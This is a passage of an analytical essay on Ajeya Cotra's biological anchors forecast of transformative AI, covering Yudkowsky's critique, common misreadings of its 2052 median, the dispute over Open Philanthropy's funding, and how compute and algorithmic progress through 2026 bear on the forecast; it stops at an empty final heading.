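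Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky had much evidence for his "probably". Karnofsky pointed out that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and that neural networks had been a leading candidate for much of the history of AI. He suspected that researchers had changed methods more often before 2012 because they were making less progress. Yudkowsky relied on the fact that researchers had replaced every earlier method.

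Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Karnofsky was assuming what Yudkowsky disputed. Shimi argued that evolution and human research both search through possible designs for a mind, but they take different paths and may not even look in the same places. Evolution makes blind changes, while researchers build on insights. The amount of computation evolution used therefore doesn't indicate how much researchers will need, unless someone shows that the two paths are connected. Shimi thought the burden of proof lay with those who used the anchors. He accepted that simulating all of evolution in enough detail would give an upper bound, but he considered it irrelevant to any date because the number was so vast and the necessary detail so uncertain.

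Another commenter thought the paths were connected because AI researchers study the brain and borrow from it. Shimi answered that borrowing from the brain deliberately and with insight is still a very different way to reach intelligence from the one evolution took.

Karnofsky replied that the comparison with evolution was a minor part of the report and served mainly as an upper bound. He argued that even if two processes are very different, it can still be a good guess that the second will need no more computation than the first. He admitted that the comparisons were loose and that the argument depended on some shared intuitions, but he thought that anyone who hadn't seen the figures should change their mind somewhat on learning them. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay gave the extreme case of someone who doesn't know whether to expect AGI in one year or in 10,000. For that person, even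 a rough idea of how much a brain or the whole of evolution computes removes a great deal of uncertainty.

Karnofsky is right that a loose upper bound is informative, but that bound doesn't support a median of 2052. The evolution anchor alone gives only about even odds by 2090. The 2052 median comes mostly from the neural network anchors, which give an upper bound only if networks keep improving as they grow to the size of a brain.

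### Whether new methods follow computation

So the two sides disagree about how likely it is that deep learning, scaled up and improved in ordinary ways, will be enough. Mark Xu, in a comment that Astral Codex Ten reprints, suggested that a forecast based on computation could still hold even if each method levels off. In his picture, more computation improves an algorithm within a certain range but barely helps beyond it, and a new algorithm mainly extends that range. If researchers find the next algorithm soon after they have the computation to use it, progress will still follow computation.

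Christiano's comparison of chess programs supports part of this. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware contributed more to matching the 1995 champion. Algorithms matter much more when the goal is to match a program from 2015, because older algorithms hardly benefit from the extra computation.

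A forecaster in 1995 who calculated when the old programs would have enough computation to play at the level of 2015 would have answered never, or given an absurdly late date. Programmers reached that level by 2015 with different programs. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, raised the corresponding problem for Cotra's forecast. If deep learning stops yielding progress and researchers switch to another method, it may need a completely different amount of computation for a model of a given size. Xu's picture gives a reason to expect progress as computing power grows, but not to trust the neural network anchors.

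### The levelling-off claim in 2026

People can check Yudkowsky's suspicion, unlike most of the arguments on either side, because it specifies a level of ability. There has been no plateau just past GPT-3, and AI systems have gone far beyond GPT-4. By METR's measure, GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person a few minutes. A model released in February 2026 reached about 12 hours, and by November AI had probably doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* adds that the scaling laws "have mostly held".

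However, these systems do not use the exact GPT architecture and training of 2021. Developers begin by training a large network to predict text, but they then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, and let it reason at length before it answers. The retrospective finds a bend in the trend around 2024, when developers began to use much more computation for each answer. Nobody has announced a plain text predictor with 300 trillion parameters, roughly the size Yudkowsky had in mind, and such a model might still disappoint if somebody built it.

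That possibility protects the literal claim but gives the objection little support. Cotra's hypothetical team has several years to improve its methods. Reinforcement learning was already well established in 2020, and DeepMind had used it to train AlphaStar. Cotra had also listed learning short steps of reasoning and chaining them together as a way to avoid the most expensive kind of training. The systems that surpassed GPT-4 are thus close to what she described, and are the kind of thing Karnofsky called a strong contender.

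The retrospective doesn't count the change of 2024 as the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky expected, and he would probably find it hard to do so himself. In the essay, he said he would place better mixture-of-experts methods, which train a network in smaller specialised pieces, "very much within the deep learning paradigm". In a 2023 interview, after the release of GPT-4, he said he had expected more distinct discoveries on the way, like the transformer, the network design behind GPT.

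He added in the essay that even a small shift would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it made costs halve faster than every two years. The retrospective puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, so costs halve roughly every eight months. By that test he was right about the calculation. But faster progress within deep learning brings the affordability date forward, so 2052 could still be a very loose upper bound.

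The evidence so far only rules out a plateau near GPT-4. Deep learning could also level off above that but short of transformative AI, and the bound would then fail. But AI is already speeding up AI research so much that a plateau would have to come soon to make the bound fail.

### How the timeline could still be too long

Near the end of the dialogue, the OpenPhil character presents Yudkowsky with a dilemma. If the big model would work, the forecast is a soft upper bound, and he can reasonably say that AGI will come sooner. If the big model might fail or need far more computation, AGI could come later, and he has no grounds for calling the forecast too long. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and splits his claim in two. He says that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and, separately, that his own view of AI makes him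 think Cotra's dates are too late.

He restated this in December 2025, writing that neither he nor Cotra had known the date and that her premises were clearly false. If people insisted that he say in which direction she was wrong, he would say her timelines were too long.

The two claims are compatible because arrival can come from a route that the model leaves out. Take the model's 47% chance that somebody can afford the big training run by 2050, and ignore any delay. Let *q* be the chance that such a run would work, and *c* the chance that some other route succeeds by 2050, independently of the first:

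> P(arrival by 2050) = 1 − (1 − 0.47 × *q*) × (1 − *c*)

| Chance that the big model works (*q*) | Chance of another route by 2050 (*c*) | Chance of arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 48% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 60% | 64% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the last row represents a position like Yudkowsky's. Someone who holds it thinks the big model has little chance of working and still expects AI earlier than Cotra did. If that chance is 20%, other routes need about a 42% chance for the total to reach the forecast's 47%. A sceptic about deep learning who lacks that confidence in other routes belongs in the middle row and expects AI later than Cotra did.

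Yudkowsky was confident because he believed researchers would find methods that need less compute. He reasoned that thirty years is a long time in a field with so many people working on it, and that knowledge rarely gets lost. He was also sure that designs needing much less compute were possible. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another in that time, and he thought it very unlikely that evolution had found an efficient program for general intelligence so quickly. Karnofsky wouldn't bet on AGI in the coming decades having software a hundred times as efficient as the brain's, whatever is possible in principle. As Yudkowsky accepted, we can't tell when people will find more efficient designs just from knowing that they exist.

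For readers who insisted on biology, he offered a rough argument about which way the computing requirement would move. In 1960, people with unlimited computing power would have had to evolve a mind by blind search, using perhaps 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent had since reduced that number by about ten orders of magnitude, towards the computation of a single brain, and he expected further discoveries to move it the same way. He didn't put much weight on this and called it "nothing but a clever argument".

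Astral Codex Ten points out that history can also support the opposite conclusion. Moravec's date was too early, by Yudkowsky's own account, and deep learning needed far more computation for training than the methods Moravec knew. The next paradigm could need even more.

The 2026 retrospective describes Yudkowsky as arguing for earlier dates because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find a better method before the 2050s. It judges that he was "basically on the mark", because deep learning has advanced much faster than Cotra assumed. His dates have therefore held up better than hers, but through the success of deep learning, which he expected to stall.

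## How readers have reported and misread the median

Yudkowsky's essay is about AGI, Cotra's forecast is about transformative AI, and her model is about paying for a training run. Many readers substitute one of these for another when they report her result, and people now cite at least five different years as her report's answer.

| Year | What it is | Whose it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
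| 2050 | Even chance that transformative AI has arrived | Cotra, in 2020 | The model's median, rounded |
| 2052 | Even chance that some project can afford the final training run | Cotra's model | Her spreadsheet with her best-guess inputs |
| 2053 | "Median date of AGI" before a later revision | Astral Codex Ten, in 2026 | Unexplained |
| 2055 | About a 50% chance of transformative AI | Karnofsky's summary of the report | Probably the model's curve, read at five-year steps |
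| 2060 | 50% chance that transformative AI has arrived | Karnofsky, in 2021 | His own judgement, lowered for the burden of proof |

The 2053 figure appears in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 revision by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which by Alexander's account moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In a post four years earlier, Alexander had given Cotra's median as 2052. The extra year may come from a rerun of her model or from a mistake. The later post also gives five anchors instead of six and puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹.

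The 2055 figure is easier to explain, because Karnofsky's lay summary describes the report as estimating probabilities for 2030, 2035 and so on, and 2055 is the first of those years by which the model's curve has passed 50%. Rohin Shah's personal median was also about 2055, but he reached it by changing the inputs.

### Affordability reported as arrival

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Cotra's exercise as "focused on the arrival of transformative AI" and gives its median as 2052, although 2052 is the affordability date. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, also treated affordability as arrival in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he wrote that her model gave a probability of more than 65% that transformative AI would be developed by 2070. This did little harm there because Carlsmith wanted to know how likely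 it was that certain powerful systems would be "possible and financially feasible" to develop by 2070, and affordability is a large part of that question.

In his 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains the falling cost and the rising budget correctly, but then treats the year training becomes affordable as the year human-level AI arrives. He assumes that somebody will pay for the training as soon as the price is low enough, and that this "will be the year human-level AI happens". Earlier in the post, he does say that Cotra found the single training run useful as an upper bound, had other reasons to try it as a lower bound, and compromised on a central estimate. But few people who cite the 2052 median include that explanation.

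Since Cotra endorsed reading the output as a rough central estimate, these reports are close to what she believed in 2020, but they leave out the judgement behind that reading. Someone who expects training data problems to cause a ten-year delay would add those years to an affordability date, but not to an arrival forecast that supposedly allows for such delays already.

### A median reported as the year

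Alexander also writes that Open Philanthropy's report "predicted strong AI in 2052". In a passage of his 2021 essay that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky expects yet another biological estimate "showing that AGI is 30 years away" to appear two years before the end of the world. Both phrasings reduce a wide probability distribution to a single arrival date.

Reporting only the median leaves out how the model spreads probability across years. The probability that somebody can afford the training run rises from 18% in 2036 to 47% in 2050, or about two percentage points a year. It then rises from 50% in 2052 to 78% in 2100, or about 0.6 points a year. The most likely single year is therefore probably before 2050. Even if the model were exactly right, the chance that the run first became affordable in 2052 itself would be only 1% or 2%.

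Karnofsky thought the model couldn't pinpoint a year because it left out important factors. Even a complete model's median wouldn't give the most likely year if the distribution were lopsided, because the median would not be at the peak.

Some people read the median as the earliest possible date. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2021 essay thought that well-read people often make the same mistake with the anchors, assuming that a machine must use at least as much computation as a brain or evolution, and so put AGI in 2100 or later. The commenter regarded these quantities as soft upper bounds. He or she thought the report was mainly useful for correcting such readers, because a median about thirty years away would sound reasonable to them and the distribution around it would get them to take earlier years seriously.

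The median alone doesn't show how likely earlier dates are, so readers have to look at the distribution. Someone who takes 2052 to mean "not before 2052" assumes there is no chance by 2036, when the model put that chance at nearly one in five.

### Transformative AI reported as AGI

In his 2022 post, Alexander uses the terms human-level AI, transformative AI and strong AI for what Cotra was forecasting. His reason is that a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would probably require AI about as smart as people. By 2026 he was describing her headline as "an AGI timeline centered around the 2050s". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls her framework the most mechanistically rigorous approach to AGI forecasting and correctly reports its median as one for transformative AI.

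A transformative model might be less capable overall than a person, so transformative AI could come before AGI. It could also come after AGI, if machines that match people at every task still didn't make the economy grow ten times as fast. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have expected something like this second case.

Misreading the median matters most when people compare forecasts. Alexander noticed that Metaculus, a forecasting site, had the same median as Cotra's model, and that 352 AI experts surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues had given a median of 2062 for AI that could outperform humans at all tasks. He wondered whether the agreement reflected truth or a shared bias, and decided that Cotra's result was "basically just the average thing I already believed". But the experts were predicting when AI could outperform humans at all tasks, while Cotra's model estimates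 when somebody can pay for a training run. If forecasts of such different events give similar dates, at least one group of forecasters may be answering a vaguer question than the one they were given.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to this kind of averaging. He thought people should start from Cotra's model and add whatever they think it lacks, such as progress in collecting data, rather than average its date with one from economic trends. His advice assumes that her framework is sound, but anyone who follows it has to say which event they are dating.

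### Whose number, and from when

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a 2052 median and a 15% probability of arrival by 2036 in the same sentence, but the two figures come from different distributions. The 2052 median is the model's, and the model's probability for 2036 is 18%. The 15% is Cotra's own estimate, which went with a median of 2050. The paper's next sentence gives her 2022 median of 2040, also a personal estimate. The median therefore seems to fall by twelve years, when her own median fell by ten. The two-year error is trivial, but it shows how easily readers can merge a model's output and its author's opinion into one forecast.

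Alexander attributed the prediction to "OpenPhil", although Cotra had stressed that her conclusions were not the institution's. Open Philanthropy later put her report first under "AI timelines" in a list of key writings by its staff. Despite the attribution to staff, an outsider could understandably take the first item as the institution's view.

Readers also cite figures that Cotra has since revised. Carlsmith's 65% by 2070 came from the 2020 model. In 2022, Cotra gave 60% by 2050, nearly as high a probability twenty years sooner, so anyone who now cites Carlsmith for her view is two revisions behind. Recent papers report the 2050 median more carefully. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, gives both the 2050 and 2040 medians and says when each forecast was made. But it includes none of her forecasts after 2022, and Cotra has since come to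 expect AI that beats experts at all remote work in the early 2030s.

The review cites faster algorithmic progress and the success of scaling as the reasons for the move to 2040. It omits the reason Cotra gave first, that she now required the model to do less. Without that reason, the ten-year shift looks like a measure of how much faster the field had moved.

### How far the authors invited this

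People who cite Cotra's report see transformative AI in its title, but they don't see the title of its spreadsheet, which mentions affordability.

Karnofsky's lay summary did more to spread the reading of the median as an arrival date, because it was written for people who would never open the report. It introduces its series as a summary of research on "forecasting one number: the year by which transformative AI will be developed". Below the main chart, Karnofsky tells readers that they can "roughly" treat the height of the curve as the chance that transformative AI has arrived by a given year. He mentions "some additional nuance in the report", which is that the curve shows when somebody could afford the training. He asks several times when the training will be affordable and warns that data and experiments could cause delays, but his conclusion gives the chance "of transformative AI" by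 2036, 2055 and 2100 without mentioning affordability.

Karnofsky also changed the definition of transformative AI, the event being forecast. Cotra had defined it by economic growth, while he defined it as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future" and concentrated on what he called PASTA, systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. His definition is much closer to what most people mean by AGI. He added that his own best guesses were similar to the report's, so a reader could reasonably read the curve as his opinion too.

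Karnofsky corrected this misreading in his essay on bounding. He wrote that the report estimates when there will be enough computing power for a certain amount of trial and error, then presents that date as an estimate of when transformative AI will be developed. He stated the problem as clearly as any critic did. But he wrote the essay mainly for sceptics and people who felt confused, and the note in the lay summary recommends it to "skeptical readers", so anyone who found the chart convincing had little reason to follow the link.

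A lay summary has to simplify, and "roughly" was a fair word for a reading that Cotra accepted. Alexander's shortcuts mostly follow Karnofsky's. However, neither Cotra nor Karnofsky wrote anything like the claim that AI would come *in* 2052.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's funding

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published on 20 December, Yudkowsky (2025) used the median to criticise Open Philanthropy. He believed that the organisation and the effective altruism movement around it had held bad views about when AGI would come and how likely it was to be ruinous, that these views had controlled funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them over saner ones. His main example on timing was that Open Philanthropy's position as late as 2020 "seemed to center on" Cotra's report, "which put median timelines to AGI at 30 years later". He recalled Open Philanthropy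 staff telling him in person that the report was representative, and that his Machine Intelligence Research Institute should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly such views.

He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He would not count public statements that conceded a 10% chance by 2036. He compared the people making such statements to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking steamship who announces, while others shout for the lifeboats, that his analysis does suggest a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

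One reply in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* held that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had been aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than thirty years and risk above 10%. The commenter said many staff gave these scenarios extra attention, whatever their own median, because they thought them easier to influence. The commenter cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the chance of AGI before 2036 above 10% and said this belief was important to how highly he planned to prioritise the cause.

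A researcher who had worked at an academic group with Open Philanthropy funding conceded that, if one had to ascribe a belief to the organisation around 2020, a median of about thirty years was reasonable, though it threw away "tons of detail". The researcher doubted that this median had much effect on technical grants, and said Open Philanthropy had tried not to impose its views. A staff member whom the researcher once asked for an opinion declined to give one, for fear that grantees would adapt their work to it.

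Karnofsky's reply is the most direct testimony, since he oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022. He said he had spent significant time and energy in those years on what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years. A 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed to him "plenty to motivate urgent action". He compared himself to a trader, who can decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge without a full forecast of its price. He now puts more than 50% on arrival by about 2031, and he conceded that his earlier forecasts might count as bad. He also credited Kokotajlo with having been more correct in an earlier exchange. But he thought that doing what people with short timelines wanted would often have been worse. Many of them had wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy.

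Yudkowsky had also included "Oxford EA", the effective altruists around the university, in the charge. Toby Ord, a philosopher there, answered with records from 2017, three years before Cotra published her report, when he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with five at 2034 or earlier. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered people close to Open Philanthropy as generally having shorter timelines than Cotra's report.

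If so, outsiders had little chance of knowing. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of an event that nobody has identified, but it would explain why Yudkowsky remembers one number while insiders remember a range of views.

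Neither side produced an account of the grants. Karnofsky's 2016 post is the best evidence that a modest chance of early arrival drove decisions, because he wrote it years before anyone had a reputation to defend on this point. It counts against the claim that the median determined funding, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's other complaint, that Open Philanthropy had promoted Cotra's estimate. He said he would probably not have objected if it had labelled the estimate as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. He also suspected that researchers know what a funder wants to hear without being told.

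Matthew Barnett, who had worked on Epoch AI's Direct Approach, disputed that the forecast had been about AGI. He quoted Cotra's definition, which requires software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold. Barnett still thought a median of around 2050 was reasonable for such software, and his own median was about 2045.

He is right about the wording, which Yudkowsky misreported as "AGI". But the definition is a weaker defense than it looks, because slow adoption by businesses doesn't postpone the date. Defending 2045 requires believing that very capable AI would fail to produce such growth even when fully used.

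Another commenter tried to convert the forecast before judging it, guessing that Cotra's 2050 median implied about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy without people. Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's prediction would look better than Cotra's if such an AI came before 2037, and worse if it came later, and gave 55% to the earlier outcome. Comparing the two dates requires some conversion of this kind because they refer to different events.

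### What the confusion costs a planner

Suppose that in 2021 somebody was deciding whether to start a programme that would take twenty years to produce results, such as encouraging school students to become safety researchers. They would need to know the chance that transformative AI arrives before the programme finishes in 2041. The table uses linear interpolation between the published figures.

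| How the planner reads the forecast | Chance of arrival by 2041 |
|---|---|
| 2052 is the earliest possible date | 0% |
| 2052 is the median for affordability, and arrival always takes five more years | 18% |
| 2050 is Cotra's median for arrival | about 28% |
| Her 2022 figures have replaced the 2020 ones | about 51% |

Confusing affordability with arrival changes the answer by about ten points here. Mistaking a median for an earliest date, or relying on a forecast its author has withdrawn, changes it by more than twice as much. The planner in the top row would start the programme without hesitation, while the one in the bottom row would see roughly even odds.

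Many decisions are less sensitive than this one. Alexander asked in 2022 what he would do differently if he moved his dates earlier, and could think only that he would be more frightened. He argued that good thirty-year research projects were not competing with good five-year ones for funding, and that funders would gladly pay for either. The researcher who conceded the thirty-year median took a similar view of technical work, for which the only thing that matters about timing is that AI "could be soon". Misreading the median mainly harms people who must choose between quick and slow work, or who would do nothing at all if they believed they had until 2052.

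Even a correctly reported arrival date can be too late for readers who want to influence the transition to advanced AI. In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, Kokotajlo preferred to forecast the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how that transition turns out. He said he would be mildly surprised if that point didn't come by 2036, and he expected transformative AI to follow within five years, possibly within five seconds.

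## What events since 2020 say about each reading

Six of the 32 years between Cotra's draft and her model's median have passed. That is long enough to measure how quickly spending grew and hardware and algorithms improved, but not to show how much computation transformative AI needs, because nobody seems to have built it yet.

### What would count as evidence

The same event can support one reading of the 2052 median and damage another.

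| Reading of the median | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Date when a project can afford the training run | Spending, prices and algorithms follow Cotra's path | They leave the path |
| Soft upper bound on arrival | Transformative AI arrives sooner | The date passes without it, or large networks stop improving |
| Best guess for arrival | Arrival within a decade or so of 2050 | Arrival much earlier or much later |
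| No bound at all | Large networks stop improving short of transformative AI | Large networks keep improving until they are transformative |

A forecast of affordability can be proved wrong early, because people can measure most of its inputs every year. An upper bound of 2052 can't be disproved by the passage of time until 2052, but its first premise, that a big enough network would work, can be tested sooner. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) charts the prediction error of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before reinforcement learning, which has kept falling at both companies. This is some evidence for the premise and against the levelling-off that Yudkowsky suspected.

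### How fast the inputs grew

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. It measures progress in effective compute, the computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them would take 10,000 times more effective compute and about three years.

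In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports his finding that effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed about 3.6-fold. Their estimates of spending and the price of a FLOP were close. They had left out the growing length of training runs, which accounted for some of the difference. Most of the error was in algorithms, whose efficiency tripled each year when they had expected it to rise by about 30%.

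The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. The largest training run in 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and the median of Cotra's compute requirement is about 10³⁵, so effective compute had to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold a year, that would take nearly 22 years, until the early 2040s. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take under 12 years, until around 2032. Cotra's date was later than both because she expected spending to grow much more slowly after 2025.

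Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress partly because the AlexNet study she relied on implied too low a rate, about 1.7-fold a year, and partly because she assumed even slower progress than that. Over six years, the study's rate gives a total gain of about 23-fold, compared with about 5-fold under her assumption and 729-fold if gains are threefold a year. So more of her error came from the study's rate than from her adjustment to it. Alexander's explanation for the study's low rate is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while work at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement.

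Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with the corrected growth rates, but Crox had also changed another input. Crox's growth rates differed slightly from Alexander's, and raising growth from 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox then reduced the computation required from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², with 2022 algorithms, arguing that the systems of late 2024 could already do perhaps 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, so full automation could not be as far off as Davidson had assumed. With both changes, the scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035 and averaged 2030. The 2.5% is a guess, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

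Faster growth in effective compute moves the median date from 2052 to the early 2030s. The shift is the same whether the median is read as the date when a project could pay for the compute, an upper bound on arrival, or a best guess of arrival, so it can't show which reading is correct. It does show that 2052 was a poor forecast of affordability, unless the true compute requirement is far above Cotra's median. It doesn't count against 2052 as an upper bound, since arrival twenty years earlier would be consistent with that bound.

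### What a 2026 training run is worth in 2020 terms

AI companies rarely disclose how much computation they use. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

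To compare such a run with Cotra's anchors, we have to express it in 2020 terms, by multiplying it by six years of algorithmic gains:

> FLOP in 2020 terms = 10²⁶ × (yearly gain)⁶

The lowest median among her three neural network anchors is about 10³¹ FLOP, for the short horizon.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms | Compared with the short-horizon median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 100,000 times too small |
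| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ | About 140 times too small |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ | About half |
| 9-fold | 5 × 10³¹ | About 5 times larger |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10³⁶ | More than 100,000 times larger |

The threefold rate is from Alexander's retrospective. The others are from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They compared models that the same developer had trained in the same way at different sizes to see how much ability extra computation adds by itself, and credited the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. The rate is ninefold if they follow the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

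But they had enough data on only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the estimates for individual families ranged from no gain to a 50-fold gain per year. Compounded over six years, that range covers ten orders of magnitude. A 2026 training run falls short of every anchor at the low end, but at the high end it exceeds the median of the medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight.

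At the threefold and sixfold rates, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is above the median of the lifetime anchor but below that of the short-horizon anchor. It is also well ahead of Cotra's schedule. If spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, and hardware and algorithms improve as in the simplified calculation for 2050, the largest run reaches 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms in 2029 and 5 × 10³⁰ in about 2034. Her model gives less than an 8% chance that the training run for a transformative model is affordable by 2029, and about 15% by 2034. Anyone who accepted her distribution would therefore not be surprised that models trained with this much effective compute aren't transformative.

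Alexander goes further and says that the anchor based on a horizon of seconds is "ruled out", because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds but are still not AGI. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which applies to the feedback a model gets during training, with METR's, which applies to the tasks it can complete afterwards. Models trained largely on next-word prediction, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, now complete tasks that take an expert many hours. If anything, that makes short training horizons look more promising. By most of the conversions above, nobody has yet spent the amount that the short-horizon anchor requires.

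### Why the conversion is so uncertain

Kaplan's figure is an upper limit for most of Anthropic's models, but it may not cover the strongest. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used considerably less, and notes that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that larger models, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ without contradicting the statement. Nesov tried 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable. At sixfold yearly gains, that is about 1.4 × 10³¹ in 2020 terms, slightly above the short-horizon median, while Kaplan's figure is slightly below it.

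A worse problem is that an algorithm's value depends on how much computation it gets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced for language. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. At the scale of the largest runs of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a new design saves a tenth of the computation in a small run and three quarters in a run 100,000 times larger.

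No single factor converts 2026 FLOP into 2020 FLOP. Multiplying six yearly gains assumes that 2020 methods would have stayed behind by the same factor at every scale. If they fall further behind as training runs grow, matching a 2026 model with them could take far more than 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or might be impossible. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked the data to test it.

Their benchmark scores also include reasoning models, which use extra computation each time they answer. Cotra's requirement counts only the computation used in training. When the extra computation raises a model's score, the estimate counts the improvement as a reduction in the training computation needed.

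The other side of the comparison, the "2020 compute requirement", is no more certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reprints an objection from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph, who noticed that Cotra's estimate of how far 2020 networks fell short of the brain drew on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argues that such comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If he is right, the requirement is only partly tied to 2020, and nobody can say how many years of algorithmic gains to apply to it. The conversion is still good enough to show that progress is ahead of Cotra's schedule, but not to show which anchor the field has reached.

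### Whether transformative AI has arrived

World output is still growing by roughly 3% a year, far below the 30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Someone could still argue that a transformative model already exists, because her definition requires only that the software could produce such growth, and businesses take years to adopt new tools.

The argument fails because current systems can't do enough of the work that people do. Ten years of growth at 30% would multiply world output nearly 14-fold, against about 1.3-fold at 3%. If AI raises output only by taking over tasks, and the people it replaces move to the remaining tasks, AI would have to take over about 90% of all work, including manual work, for the same workforce to produce ten times as much. Faster science could lower that share considerably, but AI systems would then have to run much of science themselves.

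Current systems are a long way from doing nine tenths of the world's work, however widely businesses use them. They are closer to the less demanding standard Cotra adopted in 2022, automating most machine learning research. METR's investigation suggested that AI had about doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, but doubling the pace while human researchers carry on working is much less than automating the research. Transformative AI has therefore probably not arrived. This conclusion rests on judgements about ability rather than on growth statistics, which will settle the question only some time after the software exists.

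### When experts now expect it

| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's best human researchers | Probably 2027, without a substantial slowdown |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Cotra | AI better than any expert at all remote computer work | Probably the early 2030s |
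| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, had thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he wrote that he now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, in large part because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

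Lifland's group has changed its forecast more than once. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, imagined AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence within 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was running at about 65% of the imagined pace. At that rate the transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the group expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. By a later update in 2026, its forecast had returned to 2027.

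None of these forecasts is for transformative AI as Cotra defined it. Full automation is harder to achieve than a tenfold rise in growth, so Erdil's date of 2040 may be compatible with transformative AI arriving some years earlier. AI that can replace the best researchers at one company is easier to achieve than transformative AI. Even so, every date in the table is at least ten years before 2050.

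### What an early arrival would show

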